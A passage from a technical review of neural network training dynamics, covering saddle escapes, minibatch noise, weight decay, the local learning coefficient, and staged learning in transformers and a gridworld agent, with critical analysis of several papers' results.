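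This guarantee strengthens slowly, doubling between layer 16 and layer 256. It also depends on the size of the input matrix times the size of the loss gradient at zero output, divided by the escape speed. This ratio is never below one, and if it is 2, the published bound starts to restrict the singular values only at about layer 450. The theorem therefore gives little information about networks of ordinary depth.

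Experiments suggest the effect appears much earlier. In a six-layer network trained on handwritten digits, every layer had one dominant singular value after the first escape, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant value appeared towards the end of training.

The early layers can behave differently. Bantzis and colleagues study a network with three weight matrices on eight points spaced evenly around a circle, with loss gradients of alternating sign. If all three matrices have rank one, the fastest direction has a speed of 0.414. A direction with a rank-two first layer has a speed of 0.5, which shortens the escape by about a sixth if the runs start from the same small size. In their simulations, wider networks found this faster direction more often. The faster direction uses four first-layer units that point in four different directions, so the first layer goes from no effective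 units to four in one step.

The first escape therefore doesn't always lead to a network with one effective unit per layer. Bantzis and colleagues suggest measuring complexity instead by the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of dimensions through which the network's function can pass. They conjecture that this rank increases from saddle to saddle, but their proofs cover only the part of training before the second saddle.

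### When training does not stay close

With probability one, a random start lies outside the set where two units are equal, proportional or zero. An invariant manifold therefore explains a run only if the run stays near it.

Large initial weights usually prevent this. Jacot and colleagues scaled the variance of the initial weights as w^(−γ), where w is the network's width. As width grows, networks start closer to a saddle if γ is above 1 and closer to a global minimum if γ is below 1. In their simulations with four layers and widths from 10 to 1,000, the plateaus lengthened with width when γ was above 1 and disappeared when it was below 1. Minibatch noise can draw SGD back towards invariant sets, but through a separate mechanism from the growth described above.

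Close singular values have a similar effect even when the initial weights are small, as in the example with a ratio of 0.97. If one unit can fit everything the full network can, as in a linear network with a single output, there is no intermediate saddle.

Counting effective units also can't explain why training in the toy model of superposition moves between some polygons and not others. In the sense used by Zhang and colleagues, the model's hidden layer has only two units, which are the two rows of W. The six arrows are the columns. The effective width is one if all the arrows lie on a single line and two if they don't, so the standard 4-gon, 5-gon and 6-gon all have an effective width of two.

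The symmetry of the data matters more in this model. In the exact loss, all six inputs have the same distribution, so renumbering them doesn't change the loss. If the spare arrows have length zero, rotating the arrows of a 4(+) by 90 degrees and renumbering the corners gives the same network. Gradient flow on the exact loss preserves this symmetry, so a fifth arrow that starts at zero stays there. With 1,000 random examples the symmetry is only approximate, which is why the fifth arrow has a small remaining slope. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether particular datasets create invariant manifolds that the architecture alone does not. The exact loss of the toy model has such a manifold.

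Dead units also restrict training, and they can do so without the run staying close to any special set. A unit stays dead over a whole range of weights and biases, so a random start has a real chance of landing in that range.

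## What do minibatch noise and step size allow or prevent?

Gradient flow cannot leave a local minimum, but SGD can, because a series of unrepresentative batches may push it over a barrier. How long this takes depends on the height of the barrier and on the strength and direction of the noise. At many critical points of neural networks, the noise vanishes in the directions that lead out.

### Waiting times under uniform noise

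The simplest model of a noisy run is Langevin dynamics, which adds random motion of the same strength at every point and in every direction:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T) dB.

Here dB is a step of a continuous random walk, and T is called the temperature. The average wait before the run crosses a barrier of height h grows roughly like exp(h/T). When h is ten times T, this factor is about 22,000. Halving T raises it to about 485 million.

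The factor in front of the exponential depends on the shape of the well that the run has to leave. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, derive it for degenerate wells. For d parameters and a well with local learning coefficient λ, the mean waiting time τ satisfies

log τ = h/T + (λ − d/2)·log T + (m − 1)·log log(1/T) + constant,

with an error that vanishes as T goes to zero. The number m is the one in the definition of λ.

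The formula comes from dividing the well's posterior-like weight, proportional to T^λ when m = 1, by a measure of how easily the process crosses the saddle, proportional to T^(d/2)·exp(−h/T). At low temperature, the process spends most of its time where the loss is within about T of the minimum. This region is larger in a more degenerate well, so the process spends a smaller share of its time at the saddle and leaves less often.

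For the 5-gon, d = 18 and λ = 7, so the second term gives a factor of T⁻². An ordinary bowl in 18 dimensions has λ = 9, which gives a factor of 1. At T = 0.01, ignoring constants, the process therefore stays in the degenerate well about 10,000 times as long as in a bowl behind the same barrier. The barrier still has the larger effect as T falls. If h = 0.1, lowering T from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies T⁻² by 100 and exp(h/T) by about 10³⁹.

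The formula also applies in both directions across one saddle. If one well has λ = 7 and the other has λ = 8.5, leaving the first takes about T^(−1.5) times as long as leaving the second, or 1,000 times as long at T = 0.01. Between equally good solutions, uniform noise therefore moves runs towards lower λ more easily than towards higher λ.

Wang and Zhu assume exactly two separate sets of minima, both with zero loss. They also assume that the easiest paths between them all go through one ordinary saddle, where the loss curves downwards in one direction and upwards in the rest, and that the loss is analytic, the parameters are periodic, and the noise is uniform. SGD on a neural network meets none of these conditions exactly. Its solutions differ in loss, many of its saddles are degenerate, and its noise changes from place to place. Wang and Zhu point out that an extension to SGD would have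 to control this variation over the very long times a crossing takes. The formula gives only the average wait for a crossing, not the chance of one within a given number of steps.

### How strong the noise is in the toy model

Assuming uniform noise still gives a useful estimate for the transition from the 4(+) to the 5-gon, where the barrier in the exact loss is about 0.0005. For SGD, T is about half the learning rate times the variance of the minibatch gradient, so T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

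At the 4(+), the live spare unit outputs 1/12 on every example. When the input at corner i has the value μ, the gradient for the spare unit's arrow is μWᵢ/6. Averaged over the data, this has a variance of 1/324 along each axis. The published runs used batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005, which gives

T ≈ ½ × 0.005 × 1/(324 × 20) ≈ 0.0000004.

The barrier is about 1,300 times this temperature. Even if the variance grew tenfold as the arrow lengthened, the ratio would be 130, and the time to cross the barrier, which scales as exp(130), would be far longer than any run. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that minibatch noise alone is unlikely to have caused the transition. The more likely cause is the slight tilt that 1,000 random examples give to the loss. If so, noise would make a difference only on training sets where the tilt lowers the barrier to less than about 1% of its original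 height.

The estimate also shows that the noise is uneven across units. At the exact 4(+), the corner units make no errors on their own inputs, and minibatch noise moves only the live spare unit. Minibatch noise also does not move the dead sixth unit of a 5-gon, whereas uniform noise would let it drift until it became active.

### Saddles that SGD may fail to leave

*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes saddles by whether there is noise in the directions that lead out. If there is, the first few batches move the run off the saddle. At saddles without this noise, such as those created by symmetry, the random part of each step is proportional to the distance from the saddle. In a ReLU network, Ziyin and colleagues found that runs left the noisy saddles immediately but left the noiseless ones only after a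 long delay.

Near a noiseless saddle, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance θ by 1 − ηc, where c is the curvature of the loss on the current batch. With one such direction, θ shrinks to zero in probability exactly when the average of log|1 − ηc| is negative. For small η, this happens when

η > −2·(mean of c)/(mean of c²).

The mean of c is negative at a saddle, so SGD can always escape with a small enough learning rate, but it may not be able to with a larger one.

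For example, a two-weight network might have the loss −a·w₁w₂ near the origin, where a is 1 for half the examples and −0.8 for the others. The average of a is 0.1, so gradient flow leaves the origin along w₁ = w₂. With one example per batch and step size η = 0.5, each SGD step along this line multiplies the distance from the origin by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so the average distance grows about 130-fold in 100 steps, but a few lucky runs account for that growth. A typical run has about equal numbers of each step, and each pair multiplies the distance by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 100 steps the run is at about 0.005 of its original distance.

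In this example, learning rates between 0.25 and about 1.46 trap SGD at the saddle. Below 0.25, SGD escapes as gradient flow does, and above 1.46 it overshoots and lands far away. Using two examples per batch roughly doubles the lower threshold, because averaging reduces the noise. So more noise can make a transition less likely, whereas increasing uniform noise makes crossing a barrier more likely.

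### Collapse onto simpler networks

The same mechanism can draw a run towards an invariant set from some distance away. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, describe the competition between the loss and the noise. In one dimension, let the invariant set be the point θ = 0, and let D(θ) be the strength of the noise, which is zero there and proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The set attracts nearby runs if

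L″(0) + ½·D″(0) > 0,

and repels them if the sum is negative. The loss may curve downwards at the set, provided that the noise grows fast enough around it.

Their example is the loss ¼(θ² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1 and a maximum at 0, with noise of size ζ·|θ|. When ζ is small, the runs gather around the minima. When ζ exceeds √2, they all end at the maximum. Ganguli (2023), in *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, compares this to a mountain with a freezing top and hot valleys. The heat knocks particles around until they happen to reach the top, where they stop moving.

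Chen, Kunin and colleagues looked for collapse in practice by training two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with a smooth activation function in place of ReLU. Several layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons, as the theory predicts, but batch size had no such simple effect. In VGG-16, the fraction of distinct neurons fell sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels.

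For a two-layer linear network, they calculate which singular values the network never learns. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise and the starting weights, a singular value s collapses to zero if s < ηζ²/2, where ζ is now the size of the gradient noise. If the singular values are 3, 2 and 1 and the threshold is 1.5, training makes the first two transitions and stays at the saddle where only 3 and 2 are learned, although a noise-free path leads out of it.

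Lowering the learning rate tenfold reduces the threshold from 1.5 to 0.15 and reopens the path, but the third component now has further to grow because it shrank at the high rate. Its logarithm fell by 1 per unit of time (learning rate times steps) before the drop and rises by 1.7 per unit afterwards. Each unit of time at the high rate therefore adds about 0.6 units to the later wait. Because the later steps are ten times smaller, that is about six times as many steps as were spent at the high rate. In the image classifiers, staying longer at a learning rate of 0.1 before dropping to 0.01 left fewer distinct neurons and gave better final accuracy on new images, even though accuracy had levelled off long before the drop.

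### Movement along a valley

Noise can also move a run along a connected set of minima, where it has no barrier to cross. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* studies this motion under uniform noise in the limit of very low temperature. A simple example is the loss w₁⁴w₂², which is zero on both coordinate axes. Away from the origin, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the w₁-axis, so λ = 1/2 there, and with the fourth power of the distance from the w₂-axis, so λ = 1/4 there.

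A process that starts on the w₁-axis makes small excursions to either side. The valley is narrower further from the origin, so the slope on its sides points partly towards the origin. On average, this pushes the process towards the origin with a force that grows as 2/w₁, which is strong enough to guarantee that the process reaches it. From then on, the process stays on the w₂-axis, where λ is lower. For general analytic losses, the paper derives a candidate for the limiting motion, with the same pull towards lower λ, but does not prove that the process converges to this candidate. The results extend to training with weight decay, but not to noise that varies with position.

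With SGD the outcome can be different. Suppose a model predicts w₁²w₂·x from an input x, and the targets are pure noise. The random part of every gradient is then proportional to the gradient of w₁²w₂. On the w₁-axis this gradient points across the valley, so SGD makes the same sideways excursions and drifts inwards. The excursions weaken as w₁ shrinks, so the drift slows. On the w₂-axis the gradient is zero for every example, so a run that starts there never moves.

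In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Guillaume Corlouer observed both kinds of behaviour in simulations of one- and two-parameter models. When the valley had one steep direction, SGD zigzagged along the valley towards the most degenerate point, slowing down on the way. When the valley was flat to second order in both directions, SGD stayed where it first reached the valley, even though the Bayesian posterior concentrated on the most degenerate point and no barrier blocked the way there.

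In one dimension, Corlouer saw runs escape from an ordinary minimum to a degenerate one if the learning rate was high enough, but saw none escape from a degenerate minimum to an even more degenerate one. Moving the two minima further apart made the barrier higher but also made the ordinary minimum sharper, and the runs escaped faster. Barrier height therefore predicts waiting times poorly when the noise depends on curvature. These models are linear in their data, which makes the noise near a critical point proportional to the matrix of second derivatives. This relation may hold only approximately in ReLU networks.

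### How close SGD comes to the posterior

With uniform noise, the long-run share of time the process spends in each region is proportional to the integral of exp(−L/T) over that region. This is a posterior with 1/T in place of the number of data points. Minibatch noise varies with direction and position, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) notes that the process then need not settle into any distribution of this form.

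In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) propose a correction that models late training as diffusion through a porous material, where a particle spreads more slowly than in open space because many routes are dead ends. The distance travelled grows as t^(s/(2λ)), instead of as the square root of time as in ordinary diffusion. The spectral dimension s measures how much of the nearby low-loss region SGD can reach. If training settles into a local steady state, its distribution is proportional to exp(−L/D), where D depends on λ and s. This is a posterior with its probabilities sharpened or flattened according to how accessible each region is.

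The model fits late training well. For several small language models and image classifiers, a power law accounts for at least 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the distance. The exponent is 0.33 for a small language model but only 0.004 for ResNet-18, where training ten times as long increases the distance by about 1%. The theory also predicts that s is at most λ, and every model in the paper's table satisfies this. But s is calculated from the measured exponent and λ, so the prediction is equivalent to the exponent being at most one half.

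In a second test, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared the clusters with an approximate posterior. SGD reached one cluster more often than the posterior predicted. After the correction, the two distributions agreed almost exactly. However, the correction includes a length scale whose value they chose by comparing the predicted and observed distributions, so some of the agreement comes from fitting. Their derivation also requires λ to stay roughly constant within the region, which they say is usual only away from phase transitions, so it can describe where SGD stays between transitions but not which transition comes next.

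### One-way jumps to lower rank

Weight decay affects which transitions SGD can make. In *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2023) study linear networks with at least three weight matrices that learn to fill in the missing entries of a table of numbers from the known ones. With weight decay, the loss has local minima of several ranks. Wang and Jacot prove that if the weight decay and learning rate are small enough, SGD can jump from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one but has zero probability of jumping back.

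Three equal weights show why the way back is closed. With the loss ½(1 − w³)² and weight decay of strength β, each weight obeys

dw/dt = w²(1 − w³) − βw.

Without weight decay, every positive starting value grows. With β = 0.01, values below about 0.01 shrink to zero, because near zero the data gradient scales with w² while weight decay scales with w. This turns the saddle at the origin into a local minimum. Minibatch noise doesn't restore the escape from the origin, because the noise in each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other two weights and so also scales with w². With only two weights, the data gradient is proportional to w, so weight decay prevents escape only if β exceeds the singular value.

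The jump to lower rank depends on an unlikely sequence of batches. If SGD draws entries from only r columns of the table for long enough, weight decay erases what the network has learned about the others. For a table with n columns and at least as many rows, the proof gives a probability of at least (r/n)^N, where N is the number of steps needed, on the order of 1/(βη). With r/n = 1/2, β = 0.001 and η = 0.01, this bound is roughly 1 in 2^100,000. The actual probability may be higher, but Wang and Jacot acknowledge that the wait can be absurdly long. They also assume that SGD draws each entry independently, whereas in practice it usually goes through the whole dataset before repeating an example.

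One experiment trained networks to fill in a two-by-two table with known entries 1, 0.25 and 1, where the rank-one solution puts 4 in the empty cell. A three-layer network trained with β = 0.1 and η = 0.2 jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. Separate runs branched off from various points in that training, with much weaker weight decay and a lower learning rate. The runs that branched off after the jump filled in the missing number correctly, and the earlier ones did not. In a harder version, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

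These jumps lead towards simpler solutions, while the transitions in the toy model of superposition lead towards higher λ, because different changes lower the loss in each case. In the toy model, runs start with a high loss, and using another corner reduces the error. The loss contains no penalty on weights, so nothing opposes the growth of a live unit that can reduce the error. In the table-filling task, the network already fits the known entries. A lower rank reduces the penalty while adding little or no error, and noise occasionally moves the network to a lower rank. A single run can gain rank while it fits the data and lose some of it later.

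If the noise were uniform, SGD could reverse every jump and would spend most of its time at the minima with the lowest loss. Wang and Jacot prove that SGD instead ends near rank one or lower if run for long enough, even if the data require a higher rank, so the useful solutions are ones it passes through on the way.

### Grokking as an escape from a trap

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) report jumps in the other direction in similar networks. They trained three-layer linear networks with 170 parameters on data with two singular values, 0.9 and 0.8. To trap a network in a low-rank state, they first trained it with weight decay strong enough to remove one or both components, then reduced the weight decay to β = 0.32 and continued training. They used a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.08, and repeated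 each experiment with 50 seeds.

| Starting state | What happened at β = 0.32 |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Reached rank two in about 10 epochs |
| Trapped at rank one | Stayed for about 5,500 epochs, then jumped to rank two |
| Trapped at rank zero | Reached rank one after more than 7,000 epochs, and needed more than 10,000 in total |

They compare the long plateau and sudden improvement to grokking. To test whether noise causes the escape, they varied the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.005 and measured the time to leave rank one. If it does, the logarithm of the time should be linear in 1/T, where T is taken to be proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The fit had an R² of 0.991, but a delay inversely proportional to the learning rate, with no barrier, would give an R² of 0.91 at the same five values, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

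The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15, while Ersoy and Wiesner calculate only 0.003 along the easiest path. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in parameter space. But in the standard formula for ordinary wells, those directions contribute a factor that does not depend on T, so they would shift the line without making it steeper. A more natural explanation is that the noise is weaker in the escape direction than on average, as we would expect near a low-rank solution. The true temperature for the escape would then be lower than their estimate, and the barrier inferred from the slope would be too high.

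The choice of β is also a problem. By the paper's equations, the rank-one and rank-two solutions have equal loss at β = (0.8/2)^(4/3), or about 0.295. At β = 0.32, the rank-one solution would therefore have the lower loss, so it would not be a trap above a better solution. The same equations give a barrier of about 0.028 instead of 0.003.

Another run was closer to ordinary grokking, and the gap between training and test error closed after about 1,500 epochs. It used 25 training examples and a reported batch size of 64. Unless the batches contained repeated examples, each batch was the entire training set, so there was no minibatch noise to cause an escape.

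Wang and Jacot's theorem does not rule out these upward jumps, because it holds only for sufficiently small weight decay and learning rates, and 0.32 may be too large. But Ersoy and Wiesner do not explain how the noise overcomes weight decay when the missing component is close to zero. Their experiments show that a network can stay for thousands of epochs in a state that random initialization would avoid, but the evidence that noise lets the network leave that state is weaker.

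### When noise hardly changes the path

Most of this evidence comes from training that repeats the same examples many times. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compare this kind of training with single-pass training, which uses each example once and is common for large language models. They trained a ResNet-18 on five million synthetic images and the language model GPT-2-small on web text, with several batch sizes. They also trained a third network on ImageNet for ten epochs, using altered copies of the images to approximate a single pass.

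When training repeated the data, runs with small batches eventually reached a lower test loss than runs with large ones. In single-pass training, larger batches had the lower loss after any given number of steps. This could mean either that less noise leads to different and better solutions, or that noise only slows the run and adds random variation to its path.

To decide between these, Vyas and colleagues switched some runs from small to large batches partway through. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, in some cases shifted in time. Switching from large to small batches raised the loss to the small-batch curve. Networks trained with different amounts of noise also made similar predictions once the noise was equal. Vyas and colleagues conclude that SGD in this setting takes noisy steps along a "golden path", the path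 gradient descent would follow without noise.

If this hypothesis is right, the loss, architecture and initialization determine the order of transitions in single-pass training, and noise mainly affects the speed. The comparison cannot establish this for each transition, because a total loss averaged over many skills can hide a skipped plateau, and two networks with similar predictions may have different weights. The hypothesis also has known exceptions in small models, and Vyas and colleagues do not extend it to weights, which differ between runs because of dead neurons and reordered units. It does not cover the toy model runs, since they went through the same 1,000 examples thousands of times.

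### Directions that depend on the step size

The learning rate has effects that a larger batch does not reproduce. For instance, Neubauer remarked, about training without minibatch noise, that larger steps would have produced more hexagons.

Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, prove that for some versions of SGD, the learning rate determines how many examples a network needs to find the single direction in its d random inputs that the target depends on. One example target is y = z³ − 3z, where z is the input along that direction. At a random start, the overlap between the network's weights and the right direction is only about 1/√d. The part of the gradient that points the right way is proportional to the square of this overlap, or about 1/d, because y has no correlation with z or z² that SGD could pick up sooner. One-pass SGD then needs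 about d² examples, or 10,000 for d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The square of y does have a quadratic component, which gives a signal proportional to the overlap itself, 0.1 instead of 0.01 for d = 100. An ordinary gradient step contains y but not y². Tsiolis and colleagues obtain a y² term by updating the output layer and then the hidden layer on the same example. The output weight already depends on y when it enters the hidden layer's gradient, so the gradient gains a y² term multiplied by the output layer's learning rate. If that rate is large enough, the new term dominates and about d examples suffice, but if it is too small, the method is no better than ordinary SGD. Taking two successive steps on the same batch has a similar threshold.

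For d = 100, 1,000 examples are more than the smaller requirement but less than the larger, so the same network trained on the same data would learn the direction at one learning rate and appear unable to learn it at another. Plain one-pass SGD has no such threshold, because it uses each example in only one update and no y² term arises at any learning rate.

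## Do transformers and reinforcement-learning agents show the same restrictions?

Larger networks also learn in stages, often in the same order from run to run, though some runs skip a stage that others pass through. But nobody has yet shown that a particular transition is impossible in these networks. Researchers have no list of a transformer's critical points, so they track its behaviour and its estimated λ instead.

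### Estimating λ in a large network

In a network with millions of parameters, researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters near the current setting w* and measuring how much the loss rises. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use

estimate of λ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*),

where the samples come from a distribution proportional to

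exp(−nβ·L(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²).

The sampler takes gradient steps on random batches and adds noise to each step. The number nβ sets how strongly it favours low loss, and γ sets how strongly it is drawn back to w*. At a minimum of the loss, if nβ is large and γ is small, the average rise in loss is about λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives approximately λ. For the one-parameter losses w² and w⁴, the average rises are 1/(2nβ) and 1/(4nβ), which give the correct λ values of 1/2 and 1/4.

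The estimate is hard to interpret away from a minimum. If the loss slopes downhill from w* with gradient g in one direction, the samples drift downhill, and this direction contributes −(nβ·g)²/γ to the estimate. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200, a gradient of only 0.1 lowers the estimate by 50. Downward curvature at a saddle also lowers it. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at very degenerate points of the toy model and relied only on the order of the values, but even the order can be wrong if the slope differs between the points.

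A larger γ reduces this error but causes another. A direction with upward curvature h should contribute 1/2, but it contributes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ).

With the same settings, a curvature of 0.2 counts for only 1/4. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training when γ is large enough, but a stable estimate can still be too low.

Elliott and colleagues warn that in reinforcement learning, the sampler may drift to parameters where the agent behaves like an untrained one. Because the agent's error has an upper limit, the estimate then contains little information about w*. Elliott and colleagues also note that sampling with a fixed step size is probably biased by an unknown amount. Researchers tune the settings separately for each study, so λ values from different studies are not directly comparable.

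### A detour through a general solution

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* studies a transition between two solutions known in advance. Each training sequence contains 16 input-output pairs (x, y). Each input is a list of eight random numbers, and its output is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights, called a task, come from a fixed list of M tasks and stay the same within a sequence. The network must infer them from the earlier pairs.

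One good method is ridge regression, which assumes the weights are drawn from a Gaussian and therefore also works on new tasks. The other is to average the tasks on the list, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs seen so far. This specialised solution has a lower loss on the training tasks for every finite M, but does worse on new ones.

The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps at each of 24 values of M, always from the same initial weights. They tracked its progress by measuring the loss on new tasks, which falls as the network approaches ridge regression and rises as it specialises.

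| Number of tasks M | Route |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Straight to the specialised solution |
| 6 and 8 | Partly towards ridge, then specialised |
| 16 to 128 | Close to ridge, then specialised |
| 182 and 256 | Close to ridge, then part of the way to the specialised solution |
| 362 and above | To ridge, with no departure |

The turn away from ridge came at about step 2,600 for M = 16 and step 14,700 for M = 128.

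The proposed explanation is a trade-off between loss and complexity. With few tasks, the specialised solution has both lower loss and lower λ, so the network goes straight to it. With more tasks, the specialised solution has a higher λ than ridge, so the network approaches ridge first. With very many tasks, the reduction in loss is too small to outweigh the extra complexity within the length of training.

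The estimates partly support this. Among fully trained networks, the specialised solution's λ rises with M and passes ridge's λ at about the value of M where the detour first appears. However, it stops rising above M = 32, possibly because the networks only approximate the specialised solution. The sampling was also least settled for the final networks with small M, which represent the specialised solution in this comparison. During training, λ spikes near the turn for some of the smaller values of M that show the detour. For the larger values, the spike is weak or absent, and a general fall in λ at about the same time may hide it.

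The trade-off doesn't easily explain why networks trained on 362 or more tasks never leave the ridge solution. Each network had processed about 154 million sequences by the end of training. If we use that number as n and ignore constants, the posterior favours the specialised solution once its loss is 0.16 lower than ridge's, even if its λ is half the number of parameters, the most a minimum can have. The loss gap between the two ideal methods at M = 362 is probably above 0.5, because about four pairs are usually enough to identify one task out of 362, while ridge needs about eight pairs to determine eight weights.

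So either the network cannot represent the specialised solution well enough, or its training does not follow the posterior in this simple way. Smaller transformers stopped leaving ridge at slightly lower values of M, which suggests capacity plays some part. The paper also considers whether training was too short or the networks lost their ability to change, and leaves the question open.

### An agent that skips a phase

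Elliott and colleagues trained a convolutional network to move a mouse to cheese on an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese is in a random cell with probability α, and otherwise in the top-left corner. The reward for reaching it in T moves is the discount factor to the power T − 1, so a lower discount factor penalises long routes more. Regret, which is the best possible average reward minus the agent's average reward, takes the place of the loss.

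The agents typically passed through three phases. The regrets below are calculated for the exact policies, with α = 0.6, a discount factor of 0.98 and no time limit. The values of λ are averages over 25 runs at those settings.

| Phase | Behaviour | Regret | Mean λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 0.51 | 28.4 |
| 2b | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 0.37 | 126.2 |
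| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 0 | 328.7 |

In another phase, 2a, the agent heads for the corner and ignores the cheese. Phase 2c, which is rare, is optimal only when the agent starts on one particular side of the cheese.

λ rises as regret falls, as Elliott and colleagues predicted. But the sequence breaks the rule that each transition should reduce the loss less per unit of λ than the one before. Going from phase 1 to phase 2b costs about 700 units of λ per unit of regret removed, while going from 2b to 3 costs only about 540. By the free-energy formula without its constants, phase 3 overtakes phase 1 before phase 2b does, so phase 2b never has the largest share of the posterior. Yet 23 of the 25 training runs passed through all three phases. Elliott and colleagues tested the difference between the two costs for another purpose, to show that λ is not just a linear function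 of regret, and found it statistically significant (p ≈ 0.0001).

The experiments also covered α from 0.4 to 0.7 and discount factors from 0.97 to 0.99, with 14 or 15 runs for each combination. At a discount factor of 0.99, every run with α = 0.6 or 0.7 skipped phase 2b and went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. At 0.98, only some runs with α = 0.7 skipped it. An agent trained with α = 0 never learns to seek the cheese outside the corner, and one trained with α = 1 has no reason to favour the corner.

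The settings also change the timing. Where phase 2b occurred, the number of training steps between phase 1 and phase 2b closely followed

−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − discount factor).

This gives about 740 steps for α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.97, and about 990 steps for 0.98. A higher discount factor reduces the penalty for phase 1's slow, random route, so there is less to gain by leaving it. At a discount factor of 0.98, raising α from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the gain of the 2b-to-3 transition from 0.37 to 0.44, but that of the 1-to-2b transition only from 0.14 to 0.15. Both changes disfavor phase 2b, whether the explanation is a posterior or a race between two improvements during training.

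"Skipped" has a looser meaning here than in the toy model. Elliott and colleagues count an agent as being in a phase when its policy's distance from that phase is no more than 15% of the maximum possible. An agent that passed just outside this limit, or was in the phase only between two saved checkpoints, would therefore count as having skipped it. The exact phases are also not critical points, because they require some moves to have probability zero, which the network's output function can approach but never reach.

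### Stages in which λ and the loss both fall

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of two transformers into stages using λ alone. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned the regression problem above, but with a new task for every sequence instead of tasks from a fixed list.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in λ | What the network learned |
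|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which word tends to follow which |
| Language 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common short phrases |
| Language 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | To attend to the previous word |
| Language 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | To continue repeated sequences |
| Language 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No major change found |
| Regression 1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | To predict zero |
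| Regression 2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | To infer the task from the earlier pairs |
| Regression 3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | To specialise in typical inputs |
| Regression 4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | To specialise further |
| Regression 5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No major change found |

In three of the ten stages, λ fell along with the loss. The fall was small in the language model, but the regression model lost about a third of the λ it had gained. Under the free-energy formula without constants, such changes cannot have a Bayesian antecedent. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of such stages an open problem.

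These stages are weaker counterexamples than they seem, because they may not be transitions between critical points. Hoogland and colleagues placed the boundaries where λ levels off, which can happen while the loss is still falling. In the fourth regression stage, the loss fell by only 0.05 over almost 200,000 steps, which is more like a slow drift than a drop between plateaus.

The networks also changed internally in a way that could gradually lower the estimate. Many weights in the regression model's final normalisation layer, which rescales the signal before the output, shrank to zero. The prediction came to depend on a few internal dimensions, and the loss became insensitive to many other parameters. The exact λ depends on whether a direction is flat, but the estimate falls as the direction flattens, even before it is completely flat. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200, reducing a direction's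 curvature from 2 to 0.2 lowers its contribution to the estimate from 0.45 to 0.25.

λ fell late in training in all these settings, including the regression transformers with a fixed list of tasks. In the gridworld, it fell in every run during phase 3, when the agent's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues suggest that SGD was finding a simpler way to represent the same policy. λ rises during the large early drops in loss, as in the toy model, but this pattern does not hold for slow changes later in training.

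### What would show that a transition is absent

Without a catalogue of critical points, we can't say which ones a run has skipped, or even whether a drop in loss is a transition between two of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, gives the example of induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. In controlled experiments, many heads develop this behaviour gradually, and their contributions add up to a sharp drop in loss.

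A smooth loss curve can also hide abrupt changes. When researchers group training examples with similar loss histories, they find concepts that the network learned suddenly without any visible effect on the total loss. Learning can also continue while the loss is flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found that a transformer's attention patterns improve during the plateau, before the loss drops. We would expect this near a saddle, where small weights grow with little effect on the loss, but also if the network were building a solution piece by piece with no saddle nearby.

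To show that a transition is absent, researchers would have to identify the starting state, confirm that the same network can represent the target at a lower loss, and follow enough runs from that starting state. They would also need to find an obstacle, such as a barrier or an invariant set, to rule out a transition that is only slow or rare.

For the regression transformers, we don't know whether a specialised solution exists when the number of tasks, M, is 362. Each larger task list contains the smaller ones, so this could be tested by training a network specialised to 128 tasks while gradually adding the rest. If it stayed specialised and reached a lower loss than ridge, limited capacity would not explain why training fails to find that solution. The next step would be to restart training many times from the ridge solution, with longer runs and different amounts of noise. So far there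 is only one run for each M, and all the runs start from the same weights.

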